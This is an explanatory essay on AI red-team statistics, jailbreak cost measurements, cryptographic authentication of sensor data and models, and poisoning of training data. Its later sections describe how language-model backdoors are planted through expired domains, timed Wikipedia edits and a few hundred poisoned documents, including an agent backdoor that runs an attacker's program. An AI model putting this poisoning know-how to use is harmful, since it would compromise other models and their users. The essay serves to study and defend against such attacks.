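Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

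When a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, a tester can be fairly confident that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time, and after 3,000, less than 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

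The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. A thousand rewordings of the same jailbreak are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because if the first fails, the rest probably will too.

An adversary breaks both conditions. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who draws 3,000 inputs at random has a 99.7 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report that the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. That rate applies only to inputs drawn at random, and an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can use it every time.

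An attacker's attempts are also not independent of each other, since each one draws on the result of the last. Against one of the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker did badly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it. Attackers can also practise on one model before attacking another, whose owner would see no failed attempts beforehand. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time.

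Average rates can mislead in the opposite direction too. CAISI tried to make its agent do five things it should not do, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. If every attack had an independent 57 percent chance on each try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion (0.43^25). But when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose only to 80 percent, because some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. Anyone assessing the risk would want the rate for each attack, because a successful ransom attack does far more damage than a stray email.

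A clean red team exercise therefore shows only that particular people, with a certain amount of time, money and access, did not find a successful attack. It doesn't establish a failure rate against adversaries. The result is still useful if the testers state how hard they tried.

### Hours and dollars

Some of the most useful recent results measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole category of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. In 2026 its red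 team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, not to the models' growing ability. A developer that advertised only the five-hour figure would mislead customers.

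For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

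Fable 5 had failed a harder test seven weeks earlier. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government banned non-US citizens from using it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July after addressing the jailbreak. FAR.AI's result, published at the end of July, is evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were by then strong by industry standards, but it is weak evidence that they would stop a hostile intelligence service, for which $14,000 is a trivial sum.

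### Military programmes and secret systems

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. GARD researchers worked largely on models that recognise objects in images, and they released Armory, a public testbed on which anyone could try attacks and defences under the same conditions. A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build an exemplary red team for attacking AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic operations. The move from GARD to SABER is a shift from testing models to testing systems, which Sinha and colleagues recommend.

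The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has also tried crowdsourced red teaming. In a pilot it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts produced it. However, the participants could recognise a dangerous summary of a patient's notes, which most security testers can't do.

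A targeting or air-warning system is more secret than a medical chatbot, so the Pentagon can use only people with security clearances to test it. The 2026 competition suggests that a smaller pool of testers might miss widely applicable attacks. The most widely applicable family of attacks in that competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and a single participant submitted all 63 attacks in it. If the organisers had admitted only 20 of the 464 participants, chosen at random, the chance of including that person would have been about 4 percent. The chance of finding these attacks could have been higher, because a competent recruiter would do better than random selection and somebody else might have had the same idea.

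One advantage of cleared testers is that the owner can show them everything. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about all the defences in place, and a ministry can do this more freely with its own staff than with the public. It could also let outsiders attack an unclassified stand-in, then privately try the outsiders' best attacks on the real system. But foreign intelligence services could also practise on the stand-in.

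Suppose testers show the air-surveillance classifier 3,000 ordinary images of airliners and it never raises a false alert. They can be 95 percent confident that it mislabels fewer than 0.1 percent of airliners in images like those. A hostile service with a stolen copy of the model file could try millions of altered images on its own computers and use only the best one, so the red team should also get the file and time to search. If the team finds an image that fools the classifier, it still has to test whether the image works through the real sensor, at a distance and in bad weather, and whether the duty officer passes the alert on. An officer who sees the image itself may catch the error. The unit's commander needs results for both the classifier and the whole system, because the system may still work when the classifier fails, and a later change to the officer's screen could remove that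 protection without any change to the model.

### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed recent exercises and research and found little agreement about what AI red teaming was. Exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what anyone did with the results, and their purpose was often vague. The researchers accept that companies may do effective work in private, but they argue that treating red teaming as the answer to every risk of generative AI comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

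Sinha, Feffer and their co-author Hoda Heidari later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, partly in reply to their own criticism. The paper proposes that the owner and the red team agree in writing on the scope, the threat model and what the team will deliver, and that the owner commit to giving testers reasonable legal protection and letting them publish after a grace period. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who acknowledge the scepticism about AI red teaming, offer a standard format for describing each finding, covering the system, the role the testers played, the steps they took, the weakness and its impact. The competitions and FAR.AI's leaderboard go further by publishing their methods and success rates, so outsiders can at least argue about them.

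These replies deal fairly well with vagueness, but it is harder to show that anyone acts on the findings. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation ranks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. AISI shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back, and the growth from minutes to hours suggests that some of the fixes work. The US government also acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak, and its response took a model off the market for more than two weeks.

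But a fix at one company may not protect another company's models. Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting a model's training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

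## What authenticating data proves and what it leaves unproved

If the link from the sensor to the command post is unprotected, an adversary can replace the image in transit and may not need to search for one that fools the air-surveillance classifier. A cryptographic check can detect the swap in a fraction of a second, but it can't show that the object in the image is a military aircraft.

### Five properties

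When people call data "authentic", they may mean any of five things.

| Property | Question | How it could fail in the air-surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Is the data unchanged? | Someone alters the image on the link |
| Origin | Who sent it? | Another machine sends images in the sensor's name |
| Freshness | Is the message new, or is someone replaying an old one? | Someone records an image of a bomber and sends it again a week later |
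| Provenance | Where did the data come from, and what has anyone done to it? | Someone crops out an airliner's markings and leaves no record of the crop |
| Truth | Does the data describe the world correctly? | The sensor records a decoy |

Cryptography can support the integrity, origin, freshness and provenance of data, but it cannot show that the data is true, because a cryptographic check is a calculation on bits. If a good decoy and a real bomber produce the same bits, the check gives the same result for both. Cryptography supports provenance less strongly than integrity, because provenance depends on whether the device or program that wrote the provenance record was trustworthy and worked properly.

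Data can also be true without passing any check. If a farmer sends the command post a blurred phone photo of an approaching bomber, the warning is correct even though nobody can verify where the photo came from.

### Hashes and shared keys

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a command post that has the correct hash for an image can detect a change to a single pixel. But hashing uses no secret, so an attacker who replaces the image can send a matching hash with it. A hash therefore protects integrity only if it arrives by a route the attacker can't alter.

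A message authentication code (MAC) solves this with a secret key *k* that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. In a toy version, the key is a pair of numbers, *a* = 7 and *b* = 30, and the tag is the remainder when *a* × *m* + *b* is divided by 101. For the message 12, *a* × *m* + *b* is 114, so the tag is 13. An attacker who changes the message to 13 needs the tag 20, but can't compute it without knowing *a*, and a guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. The sender can use this key only once, because the tags of two different messages would reveal it. Real MACs have much longer tags and keys that are safe to reuse.

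Both ends must keep *k* secret. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so the command post can't use the tag to prove to an ally that the sensor sent the image. A MAC also doesn't stop replays by itself. For the receiver to detect them, the sender has to include in each message a counter, the time, or a random number that the receiver sent for that message.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*:

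*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = accept or reject

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, has a public key made of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and a private key *d*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes the signature *s* = H(*m*)^*d* mod *n*, where H is a hash function and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The checker accepts the signature if *s*^*e* mod *n* = H(*m*). For example, if *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the message's hash is 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The checker computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash.

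The signer must keep *d* secret, along with the prime factors of *n*, because anyone who has the factors can calculate *d*. The toy key is insecure because anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11. In real RSA, *n* has 600 digits or more, and the signer pads the hash before signing it.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message, but that person may have stolen the key. Anyone checking the signature also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate identifies the key's owner in a statement signed by an authority the checker already trusts. If a private key leaks, the authority can revoke its certificate, but this protects only those who check whether the certificate is still valid. Developers sign datasets and model files in the same way.

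### Hash trees and commitments

Signing every image separately can be slow. A hash tree lets a sensor sign a whole batch at once, and lets the owner show one image from the batch without showing the rest. Suppose a sensor records four images with hashes *h*1, *h*2, *h*3 and *h*4. It joins *h*1 to *h*2 and hashes the result to get *h*12, does the same with *h*3 and *h*4 to get *h*34, then joins *h*12 to *h*34 and hashes the result to get the root. The sensor signs only the root.

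To prove to an ally that image 3 was in the batch, the command post sends the image, *h*4, *h*12 and the signed root. The ally hashes the image, joins the result to *h*4 and hashes again, then joins *h*12 to that and hashes once more. If the final hash equals the root, image 3 was in the batch. For a batch of about a million images, the ally needs only 20 extra hashes. Only the signing key has to stay secret for the proof to work.

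A hash commitment lets people prove later that they had a piece of information at a certain time. Suppose an analyst expects State A to fake an attack on Friday but can't reveal this without exposing a source. The analyst picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the prediction *m*, and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*). On Saturday the analyst reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can check that they give *c*. The analyst can't switch to a different prediction, because its hash would be different. Both *r* and *m* must stay secret until Saturday. If the analyst hashed *m* alone, a rival could hash a few likely predictions and see which one matched.

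Commitments are easy to abuse. An analyst could publish commitments to ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a sensor must prove that it holds a secret number *x* without sending it. Everyone knows the numbers *p* = 23 and *g* = 2, and the sensor's owner has published *y* = *g*^*x* mod *p*. The secret is *x* = 7, so *y* = 2^7 mod 23 = 13.

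1. The sensor picks a random number *r*, here 4, and sends *a* = *g*^*r* mod *p* = 16.
2. The command post replies with a random challenge *c*, here 3.
3. The sensor sends *z* = *r* + *cx* mod 11. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when the modulus is 23.) Here 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, so *z* = 3.
4. The command post checks that *g*^*z* mod *p* equals *a* × *y*^*c* mod *p*. Both are 8.

An impostor without *x* can prepare for only one challenge, so it passes one time in 11. Repeating the exchange soon makes the chance of passing by luck negligible, and real systems use numbers so large that one round is enough. The command post learns nothing about *x*, because it could have produced an equally convincing record alone by picking *c* and *z* at random and calculating the *a* that fits. Both *x* and *r* must stay secret. If the sensor used the same *r* for two different challenges, the command post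 could subtract one answer from the other and calculate *x*.

Researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to prove much more complicated statements, such as that a published photo is a cropped version of one that a camera signed. With such a proof, a newspaper could crop out a source's face without releasing the original. The proof would not show that the original scene was genuine.

### Content credentials

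The most widely adopted standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The standard defines a record, called a manifest, that is normally stored inside an image, video or audio file. Companies market these records as Content Credentials.

When a C2PA camera takes a picture, it turns the sensor data into an image file and hashes the file, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest. It then writes assertions, such as the camera model, the time and the fact that it created the image. It hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key stored in the camera. The manifest contains the assertions, the claim, the signature and a certificate for the camera's public key. To check the photo, a program recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and looks for the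 certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

Any edit changes the image's hash, so an editing program that supports the standard writes a second manifest. This manifest lists the user's edits, such as cropping or brightening, names the earlier version as an "ingredient", and includes the new hash and the program's signature. The old manifest stays in the file, so the viewer can trace the image back to the camera. But the viewer usually can't repeat the edits and has to trust that the program listed them all.

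The chain often breaks when someone posts the photo, because many platforms drop the manifest when they compress uploads. Others read the manifest first and show users a label. LinkedIn, for example, began displaying an icon on images with credentials in 2024. Anyone can also strip a manifest on purpose, so its absence is very weak evidence that an image is fake. The standard allows for an invisible watermark or a visual fingerprint that a checker can use to find a lost manifest in a database. These survive compression because they tolerate small changes to the image, which also makes them weaker evidence of integrity than a hash.

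Suppose someone displays an AI-generated picture of a burning airliner on a good monitor and photographs it with a signing camera. Every entry in the manifest is correct, because the camera did take the photo at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. But a viewer who concludes that an airliner burned is wrong. Manufacturers can make the trick harder by recording more about the scene, as Sony does with depth measurements that can reveal a flat subject, but a forger could photograph a model aircraft instead. Signing sensors that watch the sky, and those that inspectors install on a rival's territory, have the same weakness.

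### The Nikon fault

On 27 August 2025, Nikon made its Z6III camera compatible with C2PA, promising to protect news organisations from fabricated images. A week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack had bypassed the protection by getting the camera to sign images it had not taken.

The Z6III can blend several exposures into one picture, and it lets the photographer choose an existing file on the memory card as the first exposure. *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether that file was authentic before signing the blend. Horshack first got his camera to sign a photo of a screenshot, taken with a second Z6III that had no C2PA certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he then obtained a valid signature on an exact digital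 copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

The cryptography worked, since the pug image's hash was correct and the signature came from Horshack's Nikon camera. The provenance was false, because the manifest presented the image as a photograph. This error came from how the camera's software selected what to sign. It differs from a forgery made by photographing a screen, where the manifest is a true record of what the camera did.

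Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, saying only that it had identified an issue, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect those already in cameras. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification sites other than Nikon's still accepted the falsified images. Revoking every certificate also leaves genuine photographs signed by the same cameras without valid certificates.

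*Content Inauthentication* argues that authentication works only if it is completely secure against such edge cases. That standard seems too strict for a newspaper that knows its photographers and can telephone them. It is about right for a service that accepts images from strangers during a war, when a hostile state has good reason to look for a mode that nobody checked.

### Galileo's signed navigation messages

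A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals and from the messages they carry, which give each satellite's location and the time of sending. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Since July 2025 the European Union's Galileo system has offered a free defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

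OSNMA uses short MACs and releases each key after receivers have already collected the MACs made with it. With a plain MAC, each of the millions of receivers would need the secret key, and anyone who took a receiver apart could forge messages. A plain signature would be too long. OSNMA has room for only 20 bits per second on each satellite, so a typical 512-bit signature would take about 26 seconds to send and leave no space for anything else during that time.

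Galileo's operators prepare the keys in advance by choosing a random final key and hashing it repeatedly, so that each key is the hash of the next one, *K*(*i* − 1) = H(*K*(*i*)). The full calculation also includes the time and a fixed random value. The operators sign the last result, called the root key, and the satellites broadcast it with its signature. Receivers store the operators' public key, and they can use the root of a hash tree to check a replacement public key that arrives by satellite.

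The satellites then use the keys in the opposite order from the one in which the operators made them:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data *m* and a tag *t* = MAC(*K*(*i*), *m*), while *K*(*i*) is still secret.
2. The receiver stores both. It can't check the tag yet.
3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts *K*(*i*).
4. The receiver hashes *K*(*i*) to see whether it leads back to a key it already trusts. If so, it recomputes the tag and compares.

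An attacker who receives *K*(*i*) can't work out *K*(*i* + 1), because that would require reversing the hash. The attacker can use *K*(*i*) to make valid tags, but receivers accept only tags that arrived before *K*(*i*) was released. The receiver therefore needs its own trustworthy clock, accurate to within about 30 seconds. If an attacker can set that clock back by a few minutes, old keys become useful again. The tags have 40 bits, so a random guess succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

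OSNMA protects the content of the message, but the receiver also relies on when the message arrives. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. An attacker can pick up genuine Galileo signals with an antenna and immediately retransmit them at higher power. The tags are correct because the messages are real, and a delay of a few millionths of a second is far too short for a 30-second clock check to catch. If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna. An attacker with better equipment can delay each satellite's signal by a different amount to make the receiver calculate some other position.

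Engineers have to look for this attack by other means, such as extra antennas that can tell whether all the signals come from one direction, or motion sensors that can show whether a sudden jump in position is false. If the air-surveillance sensor took its location from a receiver under this attack, it would put a wrong position on every image and still sign each image correctly.

### The school in Minab

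On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

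The Pentagon had still not published its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold them until after the 3 November elections. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Accounts of the cause therefore rest mostly on anonymous officials.

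In those accounts, the cause was old data. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the building to US Central Command with a code marking it as a military target. The building had once been part of a military base but was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. In September, US media reported the Pentagon investigators' findings, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

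The role of AI is disputed. American officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to CCTV. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". It is unclear whether those alerts appeared in Maven.

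A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the idea that an attack on the military facility next door had hit the school by accident. That finding is consistent with the reports of outdated data, since a planner who believed the old label would also have aimed at the building.

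None of these reports alleges that anyone tampered with the target data. If they are right, the data had integrity and came from the source Central Command believed it came from. It may also have passed a freshness test, because a new message can contain a ten-year-old observation. A signature's timestamp shows when somebody signed the record, not when anyone last looked at the building.

Central Command's software could require a signed date for the last inspection of each target and block any target whose date was too old. This would be stricter than an alert, which a busy officer can dismiss. But an officer in a hurry could still sign a new date without looking at new pictures, and if CNN's sources are right, the problem in February was too little willingness to check. A valid signature might even have done harm if staff had taken it to mean that somebody had confirmed the target.

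Comparison with other evidence, such as the 2018 images or the analyst's note, could have revealed the error. Some targeting experts want to automate such comparisons, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software would check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer any anomaly to a person. Public maps can also be wrong, and a government could add a fake school to one to protect a base, so the person would still need recent images and enough time to examine them.

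## Authenticating training data, model files and inputs

An analyst who noticed that the database record of the school in Minab was outdated could in principle have corrected it. A model that has learned from a bad record has no database entry to correct, so developers need to check data before they train on it. They also need to show that the model people run is the one they trained, and that its inputs come from where they seem to.

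At each stage, somebody can sign something:

| Stage | What to sign | Who signs | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The hash of each image or page | The dataset's curator | Someone changes the content after the curator saw it |
| Training | A record of the code, settings and data used | The service that runs the training job | Someone swaps the code or the dataset |
| Publishing | All the model's files | The developer | Someone alters the model on a download site |
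| Running | A report of what software the machine loaded | The machine's processor | The machine's operator runs a different model |
| Reading inputs | Each image or message | The sensor or sender | Someone forges or alters it on the way |

An attacker who gets bad examples into the data before the curator signs it can pass every check in the table, because all the signatures will be valid.

### Datasets made of links

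Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Early research mostly assumed that an attacker could insert the examples somehow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) worked out how to do it and what it would cost.

Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, because copies of the images would be expensive to store and could raise copyright or privacy problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put new images at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60 a year.

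Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains from ten datasets to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They served no images, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of the images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60 percent of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

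Stored hashes defeat this attack. The curator publishes the hash of every image along with its address, and the downloading program discards any image that doesn't match. But the program also discards every image that a website has resized, cropped or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded the other 62 percent, nearly all of which, as far as the researchers could tell, had changed harmlessly. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can build a poisoned image that matches it.

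Hashes are less help with Wikipedia, which changes constantly. Developers train on snapshots taken on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot copies it. Editors may soon undo the change, but it remains in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English articles this way. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release, because editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes but 90 percent within a day.

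### How much poison a model needs

Large training datasets once seemed to offer some protection against poisoning. If an attacker had to control 0.1 percent of the data, poisoning a model trained on hundreds of billions of words would take an implausible amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones generally trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset that were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

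At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, compared with 0.0035 percent of the smallest's. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They poisoned the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

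Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters or more complicated behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives post-training in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the raw text from the first stage of training. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when it came across a file path containing a certain company's name. After clean post-training, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The smallest, with 600 million, did so on 13.1 percent. Tests of ordinary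 ability showed no sign of the backdoor.

Reaching these rates took roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, the largest agent still ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, though Hu and colleagues trained only one model with that many.

Post-training removes some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training (teaching a model which of two answers people prefer) deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But developers can't count on this, and it's hard to check whether a backdoor remains without knowing its trigger.

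### Poison with a valid signature

A matching hash shows that a page has not changed since the curator saw it. If somebody had already poisoned the page by then, the poisoned version will pass the check and a corrected version will fail it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in a training dataset. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates imply that an attacker could get a comment into the dataset from about 0.13 percent of pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have comment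 sections. A bot could do that, although websites that block bots would make it harder.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time before post-training, up from 52.5 percent. After post-training, the difference from a clean model was less than 3 percentage points. The effect persisted less in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models. A general slant may be easier to train away than a response to a rare trigger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

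A state can plant text openly on its own websites. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 sites spreading pro-Russian propaganda, now often called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigators who counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that its main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. Even if every site put valid signatures on its articles, they would still be propaganda, and the signatures would help only a developer who had already decided not to trust those sites.

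The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed the network's sites from their training data, but blocking known sites is not enough. For *SWARM* (2026), by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. The best language model tested scored 0.73 at finding such pages, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

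A model's national affiliation is also a poor guide to what it has learned. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models adapted from the same base for different language communities. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the worst at resisting Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one was the best.

### Signing the model and listing its ingredients

A published model is a folder of files. Under a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, the developer's software hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to guard a private key for years. With Sigstore, a developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and gets a certificate that soon expires. The developer's software signs with a temporary key,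 and a public log records the signature. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). *Sentry* (2025) applies the same kind of signature to datasets. The main risk is that someone who steals the developer's login can also sign, though the developer may notice the signature in the log.

The chip company NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, but a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

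Developers also often sign only some of a model's files. Besides its parameters, a model comes with templates and settings that determine how software presents text to it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these smaller files that works when the developer has signed only the parameters. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents the attack, but publishers on open download sites rarely do so. Many users also compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, which changes the hashes, so the developer's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the verifiability gap.

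The developer's signature doesn't show how the model was made. For ordinary software, a standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) records this in build attestations. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that the service that builds a program signs a record of its own identity, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of all the components. For a model, the build is the training job, so a customer could detect a swapped dataset by comparing the dataset's hash in the record with the one the curator published. This fails if the attacker controls the build service. In the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, Russian spies inserted their code during the build, and the company then signed the result.

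An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets, its software and any earlier model it was based on. One common format, CycloneDX, is now an international standard. If somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the owner of a hundred AI systems can check the lists to find out which systems used it. The lists don't stop an attack, and the supplier who writes them could leave something out.

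### Attestation by the processor

Someone who sends data to a model on another organisation's computer may want proof that the right model is running there. Many server processors can run a program in protected memory, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The sender checks the signature and the hash before sending any data.

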